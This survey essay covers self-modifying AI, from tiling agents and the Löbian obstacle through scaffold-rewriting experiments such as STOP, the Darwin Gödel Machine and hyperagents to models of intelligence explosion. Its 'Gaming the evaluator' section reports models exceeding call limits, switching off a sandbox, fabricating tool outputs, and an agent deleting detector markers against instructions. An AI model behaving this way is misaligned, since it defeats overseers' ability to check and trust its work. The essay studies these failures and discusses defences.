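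*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, took up this problem. An agent *tiles* if it will approve a successor with the same goals and the same standard of approval, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. The paper showed that the most natural way of writing such an agent in logic runs into Löb's theorem, and it gave constructions that avoid the obstacle. One uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can trust the next. In another, the level of trust is a number that the agent's axioms leave unspecified, so that the agent and its successor can reason in the same terms.

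These constructions proved that self-approval without a countdown is possible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not think they had explained why a rational agent should reason this way, and said the underlying puzzle was only partly solved. They extended the result to environments the agent does not fully know, but had only a crude version for probabilities. They left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it can be confident but never certain, which is the normal situation outside mathematics. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on *Vingean reflection*, the problem of reasoning reliably about a future version too intelligent to predict in detail.

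### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so it may not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong made this point in 2013, according to *Understanding Trust*, but did not show that such an agent would approve its successors.

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, supplied much of what was missing. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. As a result, it has a kind of self-trust. For example, it may now give a conjecture a probability of 50 per cent, but if it assumes that it will later give the conjecture more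 than 90 per cent, its present probability becomes about 90 per cent or more. This does not require the algorithm to assert that its later beliefs must be true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern beliefs, while a seed AI has to choose actions, including whether to replace itself. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Tiling Agents*, includes one titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

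More recent work starts from how agents make decisions. *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. A theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport shows that one such agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lists the theorem's main assumptions, which include *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. This assumption is a serious limitation for seed AI, which rewrites itself largely to work out consequences it cannot yet reach. The same document replaces one of the assumptions with a weaker one that allows errors, provided their average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

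In *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025), James Payor suggested another way to avoid this problem. A program can require a proof that its successor will have safety proofs, rather than a direct proof that the successor's actions are safe. In the valve example, A can already establish from B's code that B will act only when it has a safety proof. A no longer has to infer "safe" from "proved safe", the step that Löb's theorem blocked. Whoever runs the program has to make that inference instead. Payor expects the method to be brittle, and credits the idea to a post from 13 years earlier.

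Few people work on these questions. When Abram Demski sought collaborators for the research in *Seeking Collaborators* in late 2024, he noted that he had no funding for the project. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) still treated the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settled for approximate trust over a limited period. It traces the wider difficulty to the lack of a faithful *functional self-model*, a representation of how a system processes its inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. A copy of the source code would not be enough. Yudkowsky made a similar claim, that a program must understand its own design, but he reached it by thinking about invention rather than trust.

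### What a working proof gate can check

A narrower kind of proof-guarded self-modification now runs on real computers. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. A user's program can change the interpreter's own rules while it is running, but every change must come with a proof that Lean's checker accepts. A person or a language model can propose the change and write the proof, and neither needs to be trustworthy.

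In this interpreter's notation, (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) is normally an error because 2 is not an operation. Amin's system accepted a change that makes a number in first place multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. The proof must show that the change is a *conservative extension*, which adds new behaviour without altering existing behaviour. The requirements for approval can also change, but only if another checker one level up approves.

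The proof shows that the change is harmless in this sense, but not that it is an improvement. The multiplication itself may be a bad idea. A policy of accepting only changes that preserve existing behaviour would also rule out many real improvements, such as correcting a wrong answer.

Some improvements can be proven. A program could prove that binary search gives the same answer as a slow scan on every sorted list, and that it needs far fewer comparisons on average when the list is long. In this case, the old routine defines the correct answer. A change that lets an AI form better concepts has no such definition, because its purpose is to produce answers that the old version could not. Changes to learned systems raise the same problem, because nobody has formally defined what makes an explanation clear or a research idea promising.

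### Proof against testing

The case for proof is strongest when a program will rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of damaging the program's goals, the goals have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand. Testing would have to make each rewrite extremely reliable, and a program with damaged goals might resist repair.

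Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues against this picture in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He thinks a self-improver would need tens of important changes, not billions, because ten gains of 30 per cent multiply its efficiency by more than 13. By then the original design is obsolete and the system is a much better engineer. Developers can save up small changes and release them together with little loss of speed. An earlier version can watch its successor work, listen to its arguments and check its results, which is easiest when the step between them is small.

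The total risk can be large even when the number of steps is small. If each rewrite improves the program by 30 per cent, a millionfold gain takes about 53 rewrites. With a 1 per cent risk of corrupting the goals at each rewrite, the chance that they survive all 53 is only 59 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent risk, it is 95 per cent. Christiano's argument therefore depends mostly on how well the tests work. He expects them to work well because only an unusual kind of bug is truly dangerous, one that changes what the program is trying to achieve while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. He also thinks AI design generally has no adversary searching for rare failures.

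A search that keeps high-scoring changes can exploit weaknesses in the test even when no adversary is involved. In EURISKO, for example, the heuristic H59 took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can always reach a decision, accept every change that improves the program and reject every change that doesn't. If such a gate existed, someone could write a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code does not restore the guarantee.

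A gate that accepts only changes proven to be improvements will let through no bad ones, provided its axioms are sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because a program needs only enough good changes to keep improving, and the theorem does not establish whether the missed ones are important.

Timed tests can also hide a loss of ability, even when the program does nothing to trick them. Suppose a program can do ten tasks correctly but is too slow at all of them, so it scores 0 on a timed test. An update makes it fast at one task but unable to do another. Its score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can do falls to 9. After five such updates, it scores 5 but can do only five tasks. The gate accepts each update because the test score does rise. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the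 evaluation with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss after the first update.

Builders can apply both standards to one program. They can require proof for the few properties they know how to state, such as that a rewrite leaves the evaluator's code unchanged or that a critical routine still gives the same answers, and test everything else. Christiano suggests that self-trust should come from experience anyway. People trust their own judgment because it has usually been right, and they treat it as strong evidence but let new facts outweigh it.

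Researchers who tried to build self-programming systems also came to rely on experiment. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy surveys, held that experiment was the only tractable way for a program to program itself. Steunebrink worked with them while building his Gödel machine, and told MIRI that he did so to hedge his bets. He doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and just wait. He expected people to spend a lot of time with a growing AI, testing it occasionally, as schools test children, and correcting it when necessary.

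## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own tools

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which starts from a small amount of designer-written code that the paper calls a seed. As AERA runs, it builds models of its surroundings and of itself, and discards those that perform poorly. A prototype learned to hold live conversations with people by observing dialogue.

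AERA can analyse and rewrite much of its own structure, but its designers barred it from changing the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could edit its motivations could also escape the constraints they had set. The design also allows ready-made components for jobs such as speech recognition, so the small size of the seed understates what the system started with. The prototype showed that AERA could learn one complicated task, but strong self-improvement would also require it to get better at learning.

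Most later experiments start with a language model inside a *scaffold*, ordinary code that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop to work in. A program can rewrite its scaffold with little computing because the scaffold is only text. The *base model* inside usually stays the same, because changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) takes far more computing.

### An improver applied to itself

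Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had a language model rewrite the scaffold that called it. They began with a short program called the *seed improver*. It takes any program and a scoring function, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a practice task and a weak program for doing it.
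2. They score an improver by running it on the weak program several times and averaging the scores of the programs it returns.
3. They give the improver its own code to improve, with the score from step 2 as the scoring function.
4. The version it returns becomes the new improver, and step 3 repeats.

The practice task used strings of ten bits, each labelled to show whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the correct labels for new strings. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the base model, accuracy started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement.

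Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. The most common strategy in GPT-4's designs was to keep a list of the best attempts so far and build on those. Some of the designs resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended, though most of the underlying search methods were decades old.

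Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5 the average score fell, and only three of 25 runs gained 3 per cent or more. The score fell more slowly with Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, partly because many of Mixtral's edits were harmless changes to prompts and documentation. GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4 on the puzzle, at 65 per cent, so a lower starting score does not explain its failure. The changes it proposed were often reasonable, but it implemented them too simply or incorrectly.

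One of its failures shows how an edit can be safe for a practice program but ruin an improver. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed randomly replacing text in a program, with a small chance of changing each line. If that chance is 2 per cent, a ten-line program stays unchanged 82 per cent of the time, but a sixty-line improver stays unchanged only 30 per cent of the time, and if it is damaged, the damaged version makes the next round of changes.

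This contrast supports Yudkowsky's warning against starting from an unintelligent core. The seed improver contributes almost no intelligence, so the result depended on the model it called. But the comparison covers only three models and one practice task, and it does not show how capable a model has to be. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so it cannot return to an earlier version after a bad change. A weaker model might do better with a larger budget and saved earlier versions.

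### Coding agents with an archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that keeps such a stock. It replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
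2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The tasks came from two public benchmarks and were scored with the benchmarks' own tests. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The best agent raised the score on SWE-bench from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, and on the whole of Polyglot from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. It scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents. Some of the difference between the two Polyglot scores probably arose because the system chose an agent that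 happened to suit those 50 tasks, and the SWE-bench score may be inflated for the same reason.

The agents made practical changes. They learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to replace an exact passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers ran versions with one part removed or changed:

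| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the starting agent makes every edit, the improver never changes, so this version is weak self-improvement. It still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, although its progress soon tapered off. The other 11 points are the best estimate of what the system gained by letting improved agents do the editing. More direct evidence that these agents edited better is that 51.3 per cent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every edit.

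Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, which suggests that chance alone would rarely produce an 11-point lead. But the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each reduced version, so some of the lead may have come from extra computing.

The archive mattered even more. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

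The researchers also tested the finished scaffolds with other base models. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent with the original scaffold and 59.5 with the evolved one, so the new tools helped a model they had not evolved with. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, the gain nearly disappeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the Polyglot score more than 80 rounds of self-modification did, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0 with the original scaffold and o3-mini scored 30.7 with the best evolved one.

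### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, which sounds plausible because editing its own code is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption using finished runs. For each agent, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best score any of its descendants later reached.

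On a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, the correlation between agents' own scores and their descendants' success was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a similar system, it was 0.444. The agents' own scores therefore account for about 8 per cent of the variation in descendants' success in the Darwin Gödel Machine (0.285 squared) and about 20 per cent in SICA (0.444 squared).

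The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its lineage. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its three children pass only 3 each. Agent B passes 4, and its three children pass 6 each. A has the better score, but its lineage has passed 15 of 40 tasks and B's has passed 22, so the system will usually breed from B. It still makes some random choices, but fewer as its budget runs out.

The lineage measure had a correlation of 0.778 with the success of other descendants when agents with more test results were given more weight, and 0.512 when every agent counted equally. The second figure is not far above SICA's 0.444, though on Polyglot the lineage measure was well ahead with either weighting. An agent without children has only its own score, so the system has to produce and test some descendants before it can learn that an agent is a good ancestor.

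Starting from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and SICA 30. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead of two tasks is small. Its saving in processor time is more impressive, since it used 517 hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, though part of the saving came from running more of the work in parallel.

In a longer run from a stronger starting agent, Wang and colleagues raised the agent's score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. They then tested the resulting agent on 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, where it solved 40.1 per cent, up from 34.8 for the starting agent. A leading scaffold designed by people solved 39.6 per cent with the same base model, one task fewer. By late 2025, this kind of search could match good human engineers at designing a scaffold, but it had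 not clearly surpassed them.

The weak correlations matter for seed AI because strong self-improvement depends on how good a program is at improving itself, and the usual benchmarks measure that poorly. A search that always builds on the highest-scoring program may discard the programs that are best at improving themselves.

### Speeding up the base model's training

None of these agents changed their base models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that affected its own models indirectly. The company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score the results, and an evolutionary method decides which versions to build on. The system found a way to make an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

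The second figure is much smaller because the routine was only part of the work. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that saved 1 per cent of the total, the routine accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, and even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. A self-improver that speeds up one component after another can never save more than the time each component took, so it has to move on to whatever now takes the most time.

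AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit for a future AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) called the system a core part of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips. It had also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data) in two days, where people had previously needed months.

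This is a real loop, because Gemini models helped shorten the training of Gemini models. But the gain was saved computing time, which makes a model better at proposing discoveries only if someone uses it for more training or more attempts. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. People also had to choose the problems and supply an evaluator for each one.

### Editing the improvement procedure

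In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 followed fixed instructions for analysing failures and suggesting changes. The agents could get better at carrying out the suggestions but could not change how the system produced them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a *task agent* that does the work and a *meta agent* that edits both the task agent and itself. The base models, the tasks, the scoring method and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

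On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as its predecessor's had. The tests outside programming were more interesting, because being good at those tasks does not help an agent edit code. In one, which involved predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, the hyperagents' accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent without any adaptation by hand. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, but with only five runs of each system, the difference was not statistically significant.

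The starting score of 0 is misleading. A coin toss would get half of these decisions right, and the first agent failed only because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to use that format. Still, when the original meta agent had to make every edit, the median score after 100 rounds was 0, so it typically failed to fix even the format.

The researchers next tested whether the improved meta agents had learned anything general. They took meta agents developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept the meta agents fixed so that the test measured only what they had already learned. After 50 rounds, the median accuracy of the best graders was 63 per cent, compared with 0 with the original meta agent. Transferring the meta agent without its old task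 agent worked almost as well, at 62 per cent, while transferring only the task agent gave 10 per cent.

This is the best evidence from any of these systems that a program had become better at improving programs, and not just at one kind of task. The comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the first grading agent had the same problem with answer formats and the original meta agent was deliberately simple. When Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of hyperagent go on rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the ones that started from scratch reached 61 per cent and the transferred ones 64 per cent, again not a significant difference. The earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start but did not clearly raise the level they could reach.

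Among other changes, the hyperagents gave themselves a record of past scores and a memory for notes. In one series of notes, the program recorded that its most accurate paper reviewer, at 63 per cent, was too harsh, and that another, at 61 per cent, was better balanced. It planned to combine them. The next attempt accepted 94 per cent of the papers, and accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The program then noted that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter rules for rejection.

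That is a modest example of what Yudkowsky meant by noticing and understanding. The program identified a feature of its earlier designs, guessed how it affected the result and used that guess to choose its next change. Nobody had written the memory for it. But the program began with a language model that already contained a great deal of knowledge about keeping records and reviewing papers, so the example does not show how a mind could first acquire these abilities.

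Earlier agents usually planned each change after looking at one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task, so that the program can identify which differences seem to matter. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) mentions MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a fast loop improves skills while a slower one improves the skill that governs the fast loop. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) adds to its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most of these systems still let the program change only how it makes decisions or runs, and aims to make the wider scaffold editable too.

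### Gaming the evaluator

These systems all keep changes that score well, so a faulty score can lead any of them to keep bad changes. This happened almost immediately in STOP. The researchers had limited how often an improver could call the language model, but at first did not strictly enforce the limits. Most early programs stayed within them, but those that exceeded them performed better, so the improver selected those.

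Another fault, in the scoring code, gave one STOP program an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. This kind of error can occur when a program returns its predictions as a column of numbers and the code expects a row. With 100 predictions, the code may compare every prediction with every answer, find 5,000 matches among the 10,000 pairs, and divide by 100 to get an accuracy of 5,000 per cent.

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model's rewrites switched off a *sandbox*, a protected environment that limits what a program can do. Among 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4 did so in 0.42 per cent and GPT-3.5 in 0.12 per cent. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate. Where the models' comments mentioned the change, they usually gave efficiency as the reason. Although the rates are low, a long search makes thousands of changes, so it could still find one that switches off the sandbox and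 raises the score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and even made up the output, without running anything. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code inserted whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

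Lenat responded to EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic by putting some code out of the program's reach. Here the detector was already out of the agent's reach, but this protection failed because the agent still controlled the evidence that the detector examined. An evaluator also has to collect its own evidence, for example by logging tool calls from outside the agent.

In the hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from the agents. They point out that the agents can still game the score they train on. Keeping the test separate makes such gaming easier to detect, because an agent that has only learned to exploit the training score should do badly on the final test.

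### Weak or strong, and why progress slows

By Yudkowsky's definition, STOP with GPT-4, the full Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the hyperagents count as strong self-improvement, at least in form, because the changed program makes later changes. AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because its discoveries mostly improve other software, and only a small part feeds back into its own models.

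But these systems are strong only in the scaffold. Most of the ability to think of a good change comes from the base model, which stays the same in every round. Someone who regards the base model as the improver and the scaffold as its notebook and tools could call all of these systems weak. The same disagreement arises over human culture. A theoretical paper, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), similarly distinguishes making better use of accumulated experience from gaining access to new answers.

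The fixed model also helps to explain why progress slows. Much of what the agents fixed was an obstacle to the model, such as a clumsy editing tool or a badly formatted answer. Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of a set of tasks with ideal tools but solves 20 per cent with poor ones. Better tools can add at most 40 percentage points, and each obstacle removed leaves fewer to fix in the next round. The Polyglot results fit this explanation, since models that did well with the original scaffold gained hardly anything from the evolved one. Stronger base models have also allowed people to use simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues expect harder tasks to still need tools such as external memory.

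How soon progress stops is less certain. The researchers ended the Darwin Gödel Machine's run after 80 rounds and about two weeks, and they leave open whether a longer run would have brought further improvement. A fixed set of tasks also limits how much progress can be measured, because an agent that passes them all cannot score higher even if it keeps improving.

To get past the base model's limits, a program would have to change the model's weights. Some systems do this by training a model on data it has produced itself. Google DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against themselves, and those games got better as the programs improved. But people had designed the learning algorithm, and it didn't change during training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a version of its system that would rewrite its own training code and train a new base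 model, but leaves this for later because of the cost. Eighty rounds might require 80 training runs, most of them for models that would not be used.

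## When one improvement pays for the next

A program that could retrain its own base model would escape the limit that slowed the scaffold experiments, but it might still stall later. It can keep going only if each improvement makes possible another at least as large. Yudkowsky stated this condition in "Singularity Analysis", his 1998 reply to Max More's doubts about AI beyond the human level.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

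Yudkowsky described a seed AI's progress with three quantities. *Power* is the computing available to it, *intelligence* is how well it thinks, and *efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Over a few months its power hardly changes, so the AI can become more intelligent only by becoming more efficient. It does this by optimising its own code, and the more intelligent it is, the better it optimises.

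Suppose the first round of rewriting raises the AI's ability by 10 points, and each point gained leads to another 0.8 of a point in the next round. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and they never add up to more than 50. If each point leads to 1.1 points instead, the total passes 50 in the fifth round and keeps growing without limit.

The early rounds of self-improvement may not show whether the total gain has a limit. Suppose the first round adds 10 points and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. Ten rounds add 96 points if that multiple is 0.99 and 105 points if it is 1.01. Yet the first series can never total more than 1,000 points, while the second will eventually pass any number. Even when the total has a limit, the program can improve a great deal before its gains become negligible.

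A compiler that optimizes its own code has a very low ratio. Yampolskiy suggests that an advanced one might speed itself up by 20 per cent on the first attempt and 3 per cent on the second, and soon have nothing left to change.

Yudkowsky said that an AI has reached a *bottleneck* when more intelligence brings it almost no more efficiency. It might get past one by running ten times more slowly to search ten times more widely. That would probably not help if the bottleneck were its architecture, which he guessed would be the last one. The AI would then reach what he called the Transcend Point, where each gain in intelligence is enough to produce the next. Later, the AI could design better computers, which would increase its power too.

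He also strengthened More's argument by adding that people all have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a universal bottleneck where AIs would stop too. He replied that genes, not a person's intelligence, direct the wiring of the brain, and thinking harder does not improve it, so the human level is poor evidence of where a program that rewrites itself would stop. But he allowed that More could be right.

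How suddenly an AI would improve after a bottleneck depends partly on how much computing power it wasted before. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain, it could do the same thinking with 1 per cent of that power once it became as efficient as a brain, and use the rest to go further. If its programmers were skilful enough for it to reach the human level on a tenth of a brain's power, it would have much less to spare. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might stay at that level while computers doubled in power two or three times, though for no more than ten years.

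### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem as one of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. An AI invests mental work in better algorithms or more computing power, which let it do more mental work that it can invest again. He introduced the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to *k* = 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself.

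The chain reaction grew slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates the size of a return from the time it takes to arrive, though Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory may get large returns and still grow slowly.

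He set out three positions on how large the returns would be. In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because search problems get harder very quickly. If an effort of *w* returns only log(*w*), a million units of effort return about 14. Adding those 14 units to the next effort raises its return by one part in a million, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades.

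Yudkowsky defended the third position, an explosion. He argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on better brains had not collapsed. He added that people, unlike an AI, had never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or better mental algorithms. He called the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It counts against the logarithmic fizzle, but brains may have been harder or easier for natural selection to improve than AI is for an AI to improve.

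The paper treats the minimum conditions for starting an explosion separately from its speed. The loop requires much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since an AI could be hopeless at poetry and still be good enough at designing AI for *k* to exceed 1. Two years later, Yampolskiy wrote that nobody knew the minimum. He guessed it was about human level but could not rule out something lower. He also noted that it might be higher, because people have access to their own DNA and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

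The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the *optimisation power* applied to it divided by its *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that people and the system itself put into improving it, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does most of the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance halves instead, the formula gives infinite intelligence in a finite time. The formula fits any course of events until someone specifies how recalcitrance changes.

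### A model that can be measured

Recent work borrows a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a fixed set of computers, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. The proportional growth rate of *A* is

*c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make proportional progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

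Suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. *r* is the number of times the software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.3, doubling the effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to double the effort again.

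Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. At λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last. The second takes nearly 15 months and the tenth takes six and a half years. Progress continues without limit, but ever more slowly. At λ = 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes less than two months. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of only about 64 months.

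*r* determines whether growth speeds up, but not by how much. Most economists would reject λ = 1.3, because it implies that two researchers working at once achieve more than twice as much as one. With λ = 0.65 and β = 0.5, *r* is still 1.3, but each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about ten years instead of just over five.

No real quantity would reach infinity. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) object that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, although even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, but in the example with λ = 1.3, the eighth doubling would already have to take less than that. Jones built the model for economies whose inputs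 grow by a few per cent a year, so applying it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold is a very large extrapolation.

### What the estimates of *r* show

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* contains one of the few estimates of *r* based on detailed data, which come from the free chess program Stockfish. Its developers test each proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program, so both effort and results are documented. The central estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so a true value above 1 is quite possible.

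For four other kinds of software, including programs for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by reward), the median estimates were above 1. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess because each of these estimates relied on a single average rate of progress. The corresponding figure for the whole US economy was about 0.25 to 0.32. Research seems to yield unusually large gains in software, but self-improvement requires a figure above 1, and the best data put software slightly below that.

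In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the model to AI in a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They asked whether software progress would accelerate if AI took over all AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a colleague, Tom Houlden, then put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated that progress would first jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, and gave about a 60 per cent chance that it would then keep accelerating.

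These figures include adjustments based on judgment. One reader of the LessWrong version complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI labs, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. The wide range is therefore more informative than the 60 per cent.

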